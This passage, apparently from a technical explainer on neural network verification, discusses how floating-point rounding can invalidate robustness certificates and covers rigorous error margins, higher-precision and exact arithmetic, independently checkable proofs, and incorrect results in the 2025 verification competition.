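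DeepZ and DeepPoly account for rounding in a similar way. The lower and upper bounds need separate calculations, and standard matrix libraries usually round only to the nearest floating-point number. Jia and Rinard point out that such guarantees also depend on how the network computes its sums, so using the Winograd algorithm or a lower-precision chip can invalidate them.

A verifier can instead round normally and add a margin E from the error formula. It computes E from the largest absolute value that each activation can take, counting the bias as one more term. Widening the interval by E at both ends covers the verifier's rounding error, and widening it by E again covers the network's. A careful implementation also allows for a few extra operations and for rounding in E itself. The formula holds for any order of summation, so the widened interval holds on every machine that computes ordinary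 sums of products in the same precision. This method needs an extra matrix-vector product with |W| and produces wider intervals, which later layers can widen further.

An arbitrary safety margin, such as verifying changes of up to 0.1 but claiming robustness only up to 0.09999, doesn't give the same guarantee. Jia and Rinard reject this approach because an attacker can make the rounding errors larger than any fixed margin by scaling the network.

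Murray measured how many certificates are lost when the margin rigorously accounts for rounding error. The method bounds how far rounding can move the outputs for any allowed input, and subtracts this bound from the margin between scores. A second version also runs the network on each test image in double precision and uses the measured activations to reduce the worst-case estimate. The table shows the percentage of images certified.

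| Classifier | Ignoring the network's rounding | With a rigorous margin | With measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 95.74% | 95.50% | 95.65% |
| Clothing | 83.65% | 82.16% | 82.98% |
| Letters and digits, 62 classes | 86.17% | 85.01% | 85.66% |
| CIFAR-10 | 46.12% | 18.90% | 32.95% |

The 62-class network has the same architecture as the CIFAR-10 network, so size doesn't explain the difference. Rounding errors grow with the length of the input vector, which is about 207 times the allowed change for CIFAR-10 and 35 times for the 62-class network.

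These results are for a method that doesn't use pre-activation bounds, so they may not apply to IBP or CROWN. Murray's comparison with GPUPoly, a version of DeepPoly for graphics cards, suggests that accounting for rounding can have a larger effect on methods that do. When GPUPoly accounted for rounding in single precision, it certified almost nothing on four of five networks.

### Higher precision

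The worst-case rounding error in a sum is about 500 million times smaller in double precision than in single precision. For 4,096 terms, this error is less than one part in a trillion of the sum of their absolute values. But double-precision calculations take more memory and are much slower on many graphics cards. If the verifier uses double precision but the network doesn't, the bounds still don't account for the network's rounding error.

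Computing with exact fractions removes the verifier's rounding error, but it can take far too long. One step of the certification method took tens of hours for a CIFAR-10 network in exact arithmetic. Murray did most of that step in double-precision arithmetic, with a proven limit on the error. This cut the time to 19.5 seconds and gave almost identical results.

Using coarser numbers also avoids the problem. If all weights are multiples of one fixed step and all activations are multiples of another, every exact sum is a multiple of the product of the two steps. As long as the rounding error is less than half that product, rounding to the nearest multiple recovers the exact sum. Jia and Rinard suggest this approach, but it requires training and running a different kind of network.

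### Proofs that a separate program can check

A verifier can produce a proof that a smaller, simpler program can check. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) describes such a proof as a tree that records every split, with a list of multipliers for each final subproblem. Multiplying the subproblem's constraints by these multipliers and adding the results gives an obvious contradiction.

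The earlier argument that z₃ can't be active in the running network is a small proof of this kind. The constraints a₁ + a₂ ≥ 3.5, a₁ + a₂ ≤ x₁ + 2 and x₁ ≤ 1, each multiplied by 1, add up to the contradiction 3.5 ≤ 3. A checker can do this addition in exact fractions even if the solver found the multipliers in floating-point arithmetic. Since the upper lines contain l and u, the proof must also justify those bounds.

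The proof's size depends heavily on the number of splits. According to *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025), storing the proof can take a lot of memory even for a small network.

The checker must also be reliable. The verifier Marabou has a built-in checker, but according to *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025), that checker is written in C++ and itself uses floating-point arithmetic. *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification* addresses this with a checker written in Imandra, a language in which programs can be formally proved correct. Even a perfect checker only confirms that the proof holds for a model of the network, and that model usually leaves out the rounding in the deployed network.

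### Wrong answers in the verification competition

The organisers of the annual competition usually don't know the correct answers in advance. If tools disagree, a tool that reports a violation must supply a counterexample. According to Kaulen and colleagues, in 2025 the organisers reran the network on each submitted input and ignored the output the tool had reported.

Some counterexamples violated the property on one machine but not on another. The organisers therefore scored the results twice, once with no tolerance and once accepting counterexamples that came within 10⁻⁶ of a violation. The table shows the number of incorrect results on the regular benchmarks, including missing counterexamples.

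| Tool | No tolerance | Tolerance of 10⁻⁶ |
|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 0 | 0 |
| nnenum | 0 | 0 |
| PyRAT | 0 | 2 |
| NeuralSAT | 5 | 17 |
| NNV | 0 | 19 |
| CORA | 2 | 20 |
| SobolBox | 55 | 437 |

The tolerance makes more counterexamples valid, so more "proved" answers count as errors. Some of those answers may be correct in exact arithmetic, because a counterexample accepted under the tolerance may only come close to violating the property. SobolBox relies on sampling, and its developer describes its positive answers as unsound.

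Two benchmarks test tools for errors. Every problem in SoundnessBench has a counterexample that is hard to find, so a tool that reports that the property holds probably has a bug. SAT ReLU converts 100 logic formulas with known answers into networks. Kaulen and colleagues plan to explore using such known answers in scoring, and eventually want to require tools to supply a proof whenever they report that a property holds.
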